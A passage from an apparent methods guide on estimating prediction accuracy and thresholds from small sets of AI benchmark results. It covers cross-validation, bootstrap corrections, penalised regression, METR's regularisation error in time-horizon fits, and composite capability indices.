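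Leave-one-out cross-validation sets aside one system at a time. It is popular for small data sets because it needs no random division and keeps the samples for fitting as large as possible. But it can produce a badly wrong AUC when the analyst pools the predictions. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe’er and Korem, 2025) explains why. Suppose three of eight systems completed the attack. Leaving out a success leaves 2 successes among the remaining 7 systems, or 29%, while leaving out a failure leaves 3, or 43%. A rule that learned nothing and predicted the average would therefore give every success 29% and every failure 43%. It would rank every success below every failure, for an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5.

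Real rules predict close to the average when the signal is weak, so they show a milder form of the same bias. Austin and colleagues applied leave-one-out to logistic regressions on random data and found a mean AUC of 0.23. To correct the bias, they also drop from each fitting sample one randomly chosen system whose outcome is the opposite of the tested system's. In the eight-system example, every fitting sample would then contain two successes and four failures. On 49 real data sets, the correction raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81.

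Leave-pair-out cross-validation also avoids the problem. The analyst leaves out one success and one failure together, fits a rule to the rest, and checks whether the rule gives the success the higher prediction. The share of correctly ordered pairs is the AUC. With 40 systems, 20 successes and 20 failures, there are 400 pairs, so the analyst has to fit the rule 400 times.

These methods estimate slightly different things, because they fit rules to samples of different sizes.

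| Method, applied to 40 systems | Systems used to fit each rule | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Split sample, two-thirds to one-third | 27 | Accuracy of the one rule fitted to those 27 |
| Ten-fold, once or repeated | 36 | Average accuracy of rules fitted to 36 systems |
| Leave-one-out | 39 | Average accuracy of rules fitted to 39 systems |
| Leave-pair-out | 38 | Average AUC of rules fitted to 38 systems |
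| Harrell's bootstrap | 40 draws, about 25 of them distinct | Average accuracy of rules fitted to 40 systems |

The table gives averages, but an analyst wants to know how accurate one particular rule is, such as "a hacking score of 43 or more". Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that cross-validation estimates the average error of the rules that the same procedure would produce from other samples of the same kind, rather than the error of the analyst's own rule. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors, they prove that, once the predictors are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of that rule's true error, so it can't show whether an unlucky sample has produced an unusually poor rule. They find that the bootstrap has the same limitation.

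### Repeating the screening inside the loop

The most damaging mistake is to screen the measures on the whole sample and cross-validate only the later steps. The left-out systems have then already influenced which measures were kept, so they no longer provide a fair test.

Geneticists often made this mistake in the early 2000s, when new technology let them measure thousands of genes in a few dozen tumours. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two well-known data sets. One had 2,000 genes measured in 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal tissue), and the other had 7,129 genes measured in 72 samples from two types of leukaemia. Using a method that adds genes one at a time, they found three genes that classified the colon samples with a leave-one-out error of 6.5%. When they repeated the gene selection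 inside each round of cross-validation, the error was about 15%. For leukaemia, it rose from zero to about 5%.

They then randomly shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene could predict anything. When they selected genes outside the cross-validation loop, the average error was close to zero for rules using 128 genes and only about 10% for rules using eight. When they selected genes inside the loop, the average error was between 40% and 45%, about what guessing would produce.

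Simon describes a smaller simulation, closer in scale to a set of AI systems. It used 20 samples, split arbitrarily into two classes of ten, with 6,000 random measurements for each sample.

- Without any cross-validation, 98.2% of the simulated data sets produced a rule with no errors.
- With cross-validation after the selection, 90.2% still did.
- With the selection inside the loop, the median number of errors was 11 out of 20.

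So cross-validating only the last step removed almost none of the optimism.

Tuning, like screening, belongs inside the cross-validation loop. Analysts often pick the setting, such as the strength of a penalty, that gives the lowest cross-validated error, and then report that error as the result. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested this on random data with 40 samples and 6,000 features, where the true error was 50%. One of their two methods correctly chose its three best features afresh inside each round, but because they tuned two settings to minimise the cross-validated error, that error averaged only 41.7%. For the other method, which had one setting to tune, the minimised error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets.

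Nested cross-validation solves this problem by choosing the setting in an inner loop and testing the resulting rule in an outer loop. Varma and Simon left out one of the 40 samples and used ten-fold cross-validation on the other 39 to choose the setting. They then fitted a rule with that setting to the 39, tested it on the sample left out, and repeated the process for every sample. The result therefore applies to the whole procedure, including tuning. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone had already defined the same method under a different name. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports simulations on random data in which nested cross-validation gave chance-level results regardless of sample size.

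Varma and Simon's nested estimate was slightly too pessimistic, putting the error rate on random data at 54.2% when the true rate is 50%. They attribute this to fitting rules to 39 samples instead of 40. That can't be the whole explanation, because a rule is wrong half the time on random data whatever its sample size. A more likely cause is the bias that Austin and colleagues later described, which arises because leaving out one of the 20 samples in a class leaves slightly more samples from the other class.

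For an analyst with a table of benchmark scores, "every step" includes picking the benchmark, choosing between scoring methods, and deciding whether to drop any systems. These choices all belong inside the resampling loop, which is possible only if the analyst can write them as instructions for a program. Choices made by looking at a plot can't be repeated in 500 resamples, so the corrected figure will still be too high by whatever optimism they added.

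### Leaving out whole task families or developers

Ordinary cross-validation assumes that a left-out observation differs from the fitting sample as much as a new one would. This assumption fails when the sample contains closely related observations. If a table includes one language model with its reasoning mode on and again with it off, leaving out the first entry still leaves a very similar one in the fitting sample. The test then shows only that the rule works on systems like those used to fit it. The same problem arises with tasks from one family. It also affects the bootstrap, since a system missing from a resample may be closely related to one that is in it.

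The remedy is to leave out or resample whole groups, chosen according to how the analyst will use the rule. The comparisons of success curves described earlier left out whole task families because a time horizon is supposed to apply to tasks METR hasn't written. For a threshold that should hold for the next release from a familiar company, the analyst would leave out one line of releases at a time. If it should hold for a company that isn't in the table, the analyst has to leave out all of a developer's systems together.

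Amin (2026) used the last of these designs in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, which covered 34 AI systems from ten developers. Amin used a straight line to predict each system's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from its score on SWE-bench Verified. For each of the four developers with at least three systems, Amin fitted the line without that developer's systems, then predicted their GPQA Diamond scores.

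| Developer left out | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.5 |
| Google | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | 10.6 |
| Anthropic | 12.4 |
| **Average of the four** | 9.2 |

Amin calls this preliminary evidence that the line works across developers, but it looks weak beside the paper's other figures. The correlation between the two tests is 0.72, and the line's root-mean-square error on the data used to fit it is 8.2 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, those figures imply that someone who ignored SWE-bench and always guessed the average GPQA score would also be wrong by about 9 points. The correlation is real within this sample, but the line may be hardly better than the average at predicting scores for a developer left out of the sample.

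Leaving out a group doesn't always reduce accuracy so much. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods for predicting an AI system's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. When the researchers held out a whole family of systems, such as Google's 20 models or Meta's 20 Llama models, almost every method did slightly worse, but the best method was still the best. A tenth of a test is bound to resemble the rest of it, whoever built the system, while a link between coding and science scores depends more on how each developer trains its systems.

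The choice of what to leave out can also affect which predictor looks best. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used ratings of what each question demands to predict whether 15 language models would succeed on individual questions from 63 tasks. Predictors using these ratings outperformed methods that learn directly from the questions' text, and their advantage was clearest on tasks and benchmarks left out of the fitting. Leaving out only random questions would have made that advantage less clear.

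### How the methods compare in small data sets

Testing which correction is most accurate requires small samples for which the model's true performance is known. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, made such samples from two large datasets. One contained 466,309 pregnancies, 785 of them affected by Down's syndrome, from which they made 50 small sets with about 15 cases and 66 controls each. The other contained 32,868 first labours, 3,817 of which ended in an emergency caesarean, from which they made 150 small sets with about 25 cases and 102 controls each. They fitted a logistic regression with three or five predictors to each small set and treated its AUC on all the other sets combined as the true value.

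For Down's syndrome, the average apparent AUC was 0.915 and the average true AUC was 0.886. For caesareans, the averages were 0.741 and 0.681. The table shows how well each method corrected the difference. The last column comes from applying the same method 50 times to a single caesarean data set.

| Method | Bias in the two kinds of data | Range of AUC over 50 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Too high in both | Always the same |
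| Split sample | Too low for caesareans | Not tested |
| Ten-fold, once | None found | 0.594 to 0.773 |
| Ten-fold, repeated 20 times | None found | 0.669 to 0.707 |
| Leave-one-out | Too low in both | Always the same |
| Leave-pair-out | None found | Always the same |
| Harrell's bootstrap, 200 resamples | None found | 0.686 to 0.700 |

A single run of ten-fold cross-validation is therefore unbiased but close to useless on a sample of this size. Changing the random seed can raise the AUC from 0.60 to 0.77, so an analyst could choose the seed that gives the result they prefer.

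Smith and colleagues also ran simulations, grouped by events per variable, which is the number of cases with the outcome divided by the number of candidate predictors. At ten or more, the methods in the table that had shown no bias mostly agreed. At five or fewer, the bootstrap tended to be optimistic, especially when the true AUC was 0.71 or less, and cross-validation tended to be pessimistic by a smaller amount. The bootstrap's estimates varied less, though, so its overall error was usually smaller at the lowest values.

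Iba and colleagues compared the three bootstrap methods in 80 scenarios based on a trial of heart attack treatments. They simulated 2,000 data sets for each scenario, fitted seven kinds of regression to each data set, and repeated all selection and tuning in every resample. The three methods performed about equally well with ten or more events per variable, but differed with three or five.

The scenario most like a set of AI evaluations had eight predictors, three events per variable and an outcome present in half the cases, which makes 48 observations. Apparent AUCs were 0.11 to 0.14 too high. Harrell's method and the .632 estimate removed most of this bias, but their estimates were still 0.03 to 0.04 too high. The .632+ estimate was 0.01 too low for ordinary logistic regression and Firth's method, and nearly unbiased for three types of penalised regression (ridge, lasso and elastic net).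 It was 0.02 too high when the regression kept only predictors significant at the 5% level.

The .632+ estimate had smaller bias but larger total error for the ridge, lasso and elastic net fits with eight predictors and three or five events per variable. Its typical total error was 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the other two estimates. Iba and colleagues attribute this to the ten-fold cross-validation usually used to tune the penalties, which is unstable in small samples and makes the estimated overfitting rate vary widely. The .632+ estimate was also slightly too low when the outcome occurred in one case in 16, but those samples were much larger, at 384 observations for the same three events per variable.

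With a few dozen systems and a short list of measures, it makes sense to calculate both Harrell's estimate and the .632+ estimate, or to compare one of them with repeated cross-validation. If the two estimates differ by several points, the sample is small enough that the choice of method matters, and the analyst should report both.

### What happens with eight systems

In the previous section's example, eight AI systems attempted an attack, three succeeded, and the analyst had forty candidate measures. Three successes for forty measures is 0.075 events per variable, one fortieth of the lowest value that Iba and colleagues tested.

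A bootstrap resample of eight systems includes about 66% of them on average, or just over five. The number of distinct successes included varies considerably between resamples.

| Different successes in the resample | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| One | 23% |
| Two | 50% |
| All three | 25% |

Software can't calculate an AUC or fit a threshold without any successes, so it will either crash or skip the 2.3% of resamples that have none. The other resamples are a bigger problem because they appear to work. A typical resample has two different successes and three different failures. A useless measure has a 1 in 10 chance of splitting those five systems perfectly, so with forty independent measures at least one will almost certainly do so. Drawing successes and failures separately, so that every resample contains three successes and five failures, prevents resamples without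 successes. It does little for the other resamples, since only 22% of those drawn this way would include all three different successes.

Nearly every rule therefore scores 100% on its resample, much like the rule that memorises. A rule that does no better than a coin toss on the systems left out still gets about 83% of the original eight right, so Harrell's method reports a corrected accuracy of 83% for a worthless rule. The figure can be even higher, because a measure that happens to split all eight systems perfectly also splits every resample perfectly. If the software breaks ties by taking the first measure on the list, it may pick that measure almost every time and find hardly any optimism.

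The .632+ estimate would be about right on average, but it relies on fewer than three left-out systems per resample, and every resample is drawn from the same eight systems. Cross-validation isn't much better. Leave-pair-out cross-validation gives 15 pairs, but each rule is fitted to only two successes and four failures. With forty useless measures, there is a 94% chance that at least one will split those six systems perfectly.

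Separation also makes the predicted probabilities useless, and similar problems can arise in samples far larger than eight. Liang and colleagues simulated regressions with ten predictors at the sample size that a standard formula recommends. When the true AUC was high, extreme predictions were common even though the software reported a normal fit. The problem is worse in resamples because they have fewer distinct observations than the original sample.

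Correcting for optimism can give strange results when the sample is small. In *Prognostic biomarkers for enhanced risk stratification in extraskeletal myxoid chondrosarcoma*, Chaiboonchoe, Chanthercrob and colleagues (2026) studied 12 patients, five of whom died of the disease. They narrowed 9,909 genes to three, which ranked the patients' survival perfectly, for a C statistic of 1.00. A bootstrap with 1,000 resamples gave an average optimism of 0.90, and so a corrected C statistic of 0.10. Taken literally, this means the rule would put nine out of ten pairs of new patients in the wrong order, which is far worse than guessing.

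The researchers reported the figure openly and concluded that the model was heavily overfitted. It surely was, but overfitting alone can't produce an average optimism of 0.90, which would require the rules to score nearly 1 on the resamples and nearly 0 on the original data. A rule that ranks a resample perfectly also correctly ranks every pair of original patients who both appear in it. With 12 patients, that is about 41% of the pairs on average, so the average optimism should be no more than about 0.59. Either some of the fits failed or the calculation had a mistake, such as a score with its sign reversed. By their description, the researchers also started resampling after using the same 12 patients to shortlist the genes, so a correct calculation would probably have underestimated the optimism.

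### A noisy correction that leaves the threshold alone

An optimism correction that is right on average can still be far off for a particular sample. In the Down's syndrome data, the apparent AUCs of the 50 small sets ranged from 0.761 to 0.993, while the true AUCs ranged only from 0.817 to 0.903. Subtracting the average optimism of about 0.03 from each apparent AUC would centre the estimates correctly, but they would still range from 0.73 to 0.96. The correction removes the bias that all such samples share but has little effect on the chance error in any one of them. The apparent AUC of 0.761 was already too low, so subtracting anything would move it further from the truth.

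More resamples won't help with this, because they add no patients or AI systems. They make the estimate more repeatable for the same sample, which is why the bootstrap had such a narrow range in the comparison by Smith and colleagues. In Simon's simulation, where each data set was 20 samples of pure noise, the properly cross-validated number of errors had a median of 11 but ranged from 0 to 20.

The usual error bars understate this uncertainty. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 candidate measures, four of which mattered, and calculated standard 90% intervals from ten-fold cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve 90% coverage. The standard formula treats the 90 test results as independent, but each observation also helps to fit the rules tested on the others. Bates and colleagues propose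 a form of cross-validation that estimates the extra variation. They also call it nested cross-validation, but it serves a different purpose from Varma and Simon's method of that name.

The correction also leaves the rule itself unchanged. Simon points out that the rules fitted during cross-validation serve only to estimate the error, and that the rule to use in future is the one fitted to all the data. In the 40-system example, the estimated accuracy falls from 85% to 76.5%, but the threshold stays at a hacking score of 43, so a company that adds safeguards at that score would still do so.

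The threshold may be in the wrong place. The resamples give some idea of how uncertain it is, since three gave hacking thresholds of 38, 43 and 47, and two led to another benchmark. An analyst can report this spread next to the corrected accuracy without further computation. Averaging the three hacking thresholds would be a poor way to improve the estimate, because it ignores the resamples in which hacking wasn't the best measure.

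The error that matters most is also worth correcting for separately. In the depression data described earlier, searching for the best cut-off inflated sensitivity much more than specificity, because there were far fewer people with depression than without. A threshold for a dangerous capability often rests on even fewer positive cases, so the share of dangerous systems it catches is likely to be the most inflated figure. If the corrected share is too low, the company can lower the threshold, but it has to judge whether catching more dangerous systems justifies the extra false alarms, because the bootstrap only estimates the error rates.

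## Penalised regression and composite measures

Penalised regression pulls a rule's coefficients towards zero or another set value during the fit, so it changes the rule itself, which an optimism correction does not do. An analyst can also reduce the scope for overfitting by merging many benchmarks into one composite measure before looking at any outcomes.

### The penalised likelihood

Ordinary logistic regression picks the coefficients β that maximise the log-likelihood, written ℓ(β). Penalised regression instead maximises

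ℓ(β) − λ × (size of the coefficients)

The tuning parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the fit is ordinary logistic regression, and larger values shrink the coefficients. Analysts normally leave the intercept unpenalised, so the average predicted probability still matches the observed success rate. The main methods differ in how they measure the size of the coefficients.

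| Method | Amount subtracted from ℓ(β) | Effect on the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | λ Σ β² | Shrinks them all, but none to exactly zero |
| Lasso | λ Σ \|β\| | Shrinks them and sets some to exactly zero |
| Elastic net | λ₁ Σ \|β\| + λ₂ Σ β² | Drops some, but tends to keep correlated measures together |
| Firth's correction | −½ log \|I(β)\| | Shrinks them slightly, with nothing to tune |

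When scores on two benchmarks rise together, ridge divides the weight between them, while the lasso often keeps one and drops the other. Which one it keeps can depend on a single AI system. In Firth's correction, I(β) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data would determine the coefficients if β were correct. It approaches zero as every predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, so the penalty grows without limit as the curves become extremely steep.

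Ridge, lasso and elastic net penalties depend on the units of measurement. If an analyst measures task length in doublings instead of natural logarithms, the slope becomes 0.69 times as large and its square about half as large, so the same λ has about half the effect. Analysts therefore usually rescale each measure to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting the model.

A penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution for the coefficients chosen before seeing the data. Ridge regression gives the most probable coefficients under a normal prior centred on zero with variance 1/(2λ), and the lasso corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at zero. A full Bayesian analysis keeps the whole range of plausible coefficients, so it also gives an interval. The prior can be centred on any value, and the choice matters a good deal for success curves.

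Most analysts choose λ by cross-validation. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues tried 251 values from 0 to 64 and kept the one that predicted left-out observations best. Using an information criterion takes less computation. It scores the fit to the full sample and subtracts a penalty for complexity. An analyst who also wants to report the accuracy of the tuned rule needs nested cross-validation.

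### Penalties when a measure splits the systems perfectly

In the earlier example of eight AI systems, the hacking score separated the three that completed an attack from the five that didn't, so ordinary logistic regression had no finite slope. The table gives the penalised fits to the same eight scores, which run from 12 to 63. The values of λ apply to the standardised score.

| Method | Slope per point | Threshold | Predicted chance for a system scoring 49 |
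|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Infinite | Anywhere from 34 to 49 | Undetermined |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.15 | 41 | 77% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.05 | 45 | 55% |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | 0.01 | 91 | 41% |
| Firth's correction | 0.13 | 40.5 | 75% |

Any positive λ gives a finite slope, but a strong penalty makes the threshold estimate unusable. At λ = 10 the curve is almost flat at 37.5%, the share of systems that succeeded, and doesn't reach 50% until a score of 91. A company that relied on that threshold would expect even the three systems whose attacks succeeded to fail.

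Cross-validation can't choose a sensible λ here. If the analyst leaves out any one system, a vertical curve through the middle of the remaining gap still classifies that system correctly. The steepest curve therefore always scores best, so cross-validation selects the weakest penalty available, which brings back the original problem.

Firth's correction avoids this because it has no λ, but it pulls the predictions slightly towards 50%. Here they average 38.5% instead of 37.5%. Re-estimating the intercept to remove this bias moves the threshold from 40.5 to 41.2. The bias can be larger when the outcome is rare.

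None of these regressions narrows the range of plausible thresholds, because choosing a penalty adds no information about where in that range the threshold lies.

### Why a flatter curve has a different threshold

Making the curve less steep can also move its midpoint, the threshold. The threshold is the intercept divided by the slope, and the penalty reduces only the slope. The intercept then adjusts to keep the average prediction right, so the curve pivots around a point among the tasks, which need not be the midpoint.

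Suppose the curve pivots at a task length t₀, where the odds of success are o. The formula for the success curve then gives

h = t₀ × o^(1/b)

A smaller slope b lengthens the 50% threshold if the system usually succeeds at the pivot (odds above 1) and shortens it if the system usually fails there. The table shows three AI systems whose curves pivot at one hour.

| Success rate on one-hour tasks | Threshold, slope 0.8 | Threshold, slope 0.7 | Change |
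|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 39 min | 7 h 15 min | +28% |
| 50% | 1 h | 1 h | None |
| 20% | 11 min | 8 min | −22% |

A ridge penalty on the slope therefore spreads the thresholds of different systems apart, even though its purpose is to make estimates less extreme.

### METR's regularisation mistake

METR's time horizons contained this error until 3 March 2026. Its method was supposed to find the most probable h and b for each AI system, but the software also applied a ridge penalty, a form of what programmers call regularisation. As METR later explained, the software was maximising, up to a constant,

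10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − b²

The 10 is the value of a setting usually called C. Unlike with λ, a larger C means a weaker penalty. How strong the penalty is for a given C also depends on the scale of the weights. If 228 tasks each had a weight of 1, rescaling the weights to add up to 1 would make the same penalty 228 times as strong relative to the data.

The penalty flattened every curve. It tended to lower the 50% thresholds of weak systems and raise those of strong ones, as the pivot formula predicts, and it generally lowered 80% thresholds. METR corrected this by raising C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it too weak to matter. The correction lowered the 50% thresholds of recent systems by up to 20%.

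Claude Opus 4.6 shows the effect clearly. METR added it to the published results on 20 February, less than two weeks before the correction, with a 50% threshold of 14.5 hours and an 80% threshold of 63 minutes. The correction changed these to 12 hours and 70 minutes. The threshold formula gives a slope of 0.53 for the original figures and 0.60 for the corrected ones. The two curves cross at a task length between two and three hours, where both give a success rate of about 70%.

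This error is small compared with METR's interval for the same system, but it made progress look slightly faster than it was because it lengthened the horizons of the newest systems most. It added 2.5 hours to the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, or about a quarter of a doubling, while METR's estimates for an early version of GPT-4 and for Claude Opus 4.6 are more than seven doublings apart. Bootstrapping would not have revealed the error, because every resample would have gone through the same penalised fit.

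### Shrinking towards a common slope

The value that a penalty pulls towards is an assumption about the world. A slope of zero would mean that an AI system is as likely to complete a 20-hour task as a one-minute task, which nobody believes. It is much more plausible that AI systems have similar slopes. The matching penalty is

λ Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²

where bᵢ is the slope for system i and b̄ is the average slope. At the limit of a very large λ, this gives the shared-slope curve, which predicted left-out task families best in Barry's tests for METR.

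For Claude Opus 4.6 the two penalties push the threshold in opposite directions.

| Slope pulled towards | Slope | 50% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, at METR's original strength | 0.53 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes |
| Nothing | 0.60 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| The common value, at unlimited strength | 0.84 | 8 hours | 96 minutes |

All three estimates use the same results. If an analyst reported only that the fit was "regularised", readers could not tell whether the penalty had raised or lowered the threshold.

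When there are many slopes to compare, a hierarchical Bayesian model can also estimate how strongly to pull them towards a common centre. It treats the slopes as draws from a common distribution and estimates the width of that distribution. If the slopes look alike, the estimated distribution is narrow and the model pulls noisy estimates strongly towards the centre. If they clearly differ, the distribution is wide and the pull has little effect. With only two or three AI systems, though, the data provide little information about the width, so the result depends largely on the analyst's prior for it.

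### Penalties fail most often in small samples

Medical statisticians have long recommended penalised regression for small samples. Ambler and colleagues suggested that ridge or the lasso could produce an acceptable risk model from as few as 2.5 cases with the outcome per candidate predictor, a quarter of the traditional minimum of ten. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) criticised that minimum, finding that the problems of sparse data also depend on other factors, such as total sample size.

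The argument for penalties is based on their average performance. *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models* (van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, 2018; published in full in 2019) simulated data sets that varied in the number of predictors, how strongly they were correlated and how common the outcome was, and measured how well the fitted models predicted new cases. Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2020), in *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, count this study among several in which shrinkage improved predictions on average, and also among those in which some methods shrank too much.

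But an analyst has only one sample, so Van Calster and colleagues looked at how much the results varied between samples. They set up 60 scenarios with five or ten predictors and between 3 and 50 events per variable. In each scenario they drew 1,000 samples, fitted a standard logistic regression and seven shrinkage methods to each, and tested the fitted models on a million simulated patients. Their main measure was the calibration slope, which is below 1 when predictions are too extreme and above 1 when they are not extreme enough.

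Shrinkage brought the typical calibration slope closer to 1, but most methods also made the slope vary more from sample to sample, especially with few events per variable. The table covers scenarios with five predictors and an outcome present in half the cases. It gives the typical factor by which the slope missed 1, converted from the reported root-mean-square errors on the log scale, so a perfect method would score 1.0.

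| Method | 30 people | 50 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Bootstrap shrinkage | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Firth's correction | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Ridge, tuned by information criterion | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Ridge, tuned by cross-validation | 9.3 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Lasso | 57 | 18 | 1.4 |

Bootstrap shrinkage multiplies every coefficient by the corrected calibration slope from Harrell's bootstrap and then re-estimates the intercept. Only bootstrap shrinkage and Firth's correction beat ordinary regression on this measure in every scenario. The lasso's very large errors come from samples in which it removed nearly all the signal. Its predictions in those samples are all close to the average, which makes them useless but less dangerous than confident wrong predictions, so the measure probably makes the lasso look worse than it would be in practice.

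The more troubling result is that most methods tended to shrink least in the samples that needed it most. One of the simpler methods shows why. It multiplies all the coefficients by

s = (χ² − k) / χ²

where k is the number of candidate predictors and χ² measures how much better the model fits than one with no predictors. Suppose an analyst has five predictors. In a sample where chance exaggerates their effects, χ² might be 25, which gives a factor of 0.8. In a sample where chance hides them, χ² might be 8, and the factor falls to 0.38. The exaggerated coefficients needed the heavier shrinkage, but they got the lighter. Firth's correction was the exception, with shrinkage that tended to match what each sample needed, though it shrank only a little.

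A penalty that helps on average can still make a particular model worse. Van Calster and colleagues describe an ovarian cancer model whose developers chose 12 predictors from more than 40, using 754 patients and no shrinkage. On 312 other patients, its calibration slope was 1.09, which means its predictions were not extreme enough, the opposite of what one would expect from a model built this way. The formula above would have multiplied its coefficients by 0.89 and raised the slope to 1.22, further from the ideal of 1.

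Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, traced the problem to the tuning parameters, which analysts have to estimate from the same small sample. With 262 patients and seven predictors of blood pressure, the bootstrap estimated the best shrinkage factor at 0.94 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.18). With a random 50 of those patients, the estimate was 0.78 (0.43 to 1.21), which is consistent with either halving the coefficients or leaving them unchanged. Moving from one end of that interval to the other changed ten patients' predicted blood pressure by more than 10 mmHg.

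Signal strength matters as well as sample size. In another of their examples, four measurements explained 81% of the variation in children's lung capacity. With only 20 children, the interval for the shrinkage factor was about 0.9 to 1.1. Estimates from yes-or-no outcomes are rarely this precise.

Riley and colleagues also simulated samples of 100 to 1,000 people with 20 predictors, 15 of them noise. For samples of 100, some methods produced calibration slopes from about 0 to 5. Using ten folds of cross-validation instead of five made almost no difference. Repeating the cross-validation on 200 bootstrap samples and taking the median λ made ridge regression more stable. They conclude that penalties work best when the sample is already large enough to need little shrinkage (a shrinkage factor of at least 0.9).

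Shrinkage may work somewhat better on benchmark scores than in most of these simulations, because the scores are strongly correlated. When Van Calster and colleagues used ten real predictors with correlations of 0.5, lower than is typical for benchmarks, most shrinkage methods became steadier than ordinary regression. But their smallest samples had 30 people, 15 with the outcome, which is more than most comparisons of AI systems include. For a dozen systems and one measure, Firth's correction is the safest of these methods. With forty measures, no penalty is reliable, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend collecting more data, cutting the number of predictors in advance or not building a model.

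### Combining benchmarks before looking at the outcomes

A composite measure cuts the number of predictors without requiring the analyst to guess which benchmark matters. The simplest is the average of the standardised scores. A more elaborate version is the first principal component, a weighted sum

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_k z_k

where the z's are the standardised scores and the squared weights add up to 1. The analyst chooses the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible between AI systems. If all k benchmarks have the same correlation r with one another, the weights are equal and the component accounts for a share (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance.

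*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks, for which the formula predicts a share of 81%. The actual share was 79% among the 96 entries with scores on all 12. A share that high mostly reflects the tendency of the benchmark scores to rise together.

Neither calculation uses the outcome, so the analyst can't fit the index to the systems that happened to complete the attack. In the eight-system example, one useless index has a 1.8% chance of a perfect split, compared with 51% for the best of forty useless measures. That protection disappears if the analyst tries several indices and reports the best. Weights estimated from eight systems would also be very noisy, so it is better to estimate them from a table with many more systems.

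The Epoch Capabilities Index is built on such a table. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which they fitted to 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks. Only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores were available, too few for ordinary principal components. They instead assumed that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Two AI systems can then receive comparable values even if they never took the same test. To fit the three sets of unknowns, Ho and colleagues minimised the squared errors plus a small ridge penalty.

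That penalty pulled benchmark slopes towards zero, as METR's did with the slopes of AI systems, but its main purpose was to help the software find a solution. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is a hierarchical Bayesian model. It places no meaningful restriction on capability or difficulty. It pulls each benchmark's slope towards a shared value and estimates from the data how strong that pull should be. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a machine-learning test, have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes. An AI system needs about 13 extra index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

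Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index predicts METR's time horizon, which wasn't used to build it. They fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the systems with both figures, then used it to predict the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation. Of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median benchmark explained 62%, and two, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, did worse than guessing the average.

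Six of those benchmarks beat the index. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97%, so an analyst screening for the best predictor would have picked it. But it had only about ten systems in common with METR's data, and a 40% test set would contain about four of them. None of the six benchmarks had more than 13 systems in common. Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations are easier to get with so few points. An analyst who chooses the index in advance may miss a better benchmark, but doesn't have to decide whether a figure like 97% is luck.

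Their fitted line converts the index into minutes of human time:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 had a capability (C) of 2.65 on the original scale, which corresponds to a horizon of about three hours. An error of 0.1 in C changes the horizon by a factor of 1.45, and the ten strongest systems at the time were all within about 0.2 of each other. A small error in placing a threshold on the index can therefore mean a large error in hours.

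### What a single index leaves out

An index can predict an outcome only through what its benchmarks have in common. Zhu measured how much accuracy this loses by predicting each of four benchmarks of paid professional work or tool use from the other 11 in the set. The plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation. Ridge regression on three factors, which allow for strengths in different areas, explained 81%. With methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three factors, but these methods predicted less well overall.

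For broad abilities, then, a single index loses little, and with a dozen AI systems the four extra points wouldn't justify estimating two more coefficients. Much of the index's success may also reflect when the systems were released, since release date and size alone explained 46% of the variation in the same four benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem in an older set of results, where the main component was largely a proxy for system size. An index reduces the risk of choosing a measure that does well only by chance, but it doesn't reduce confounding by release date.

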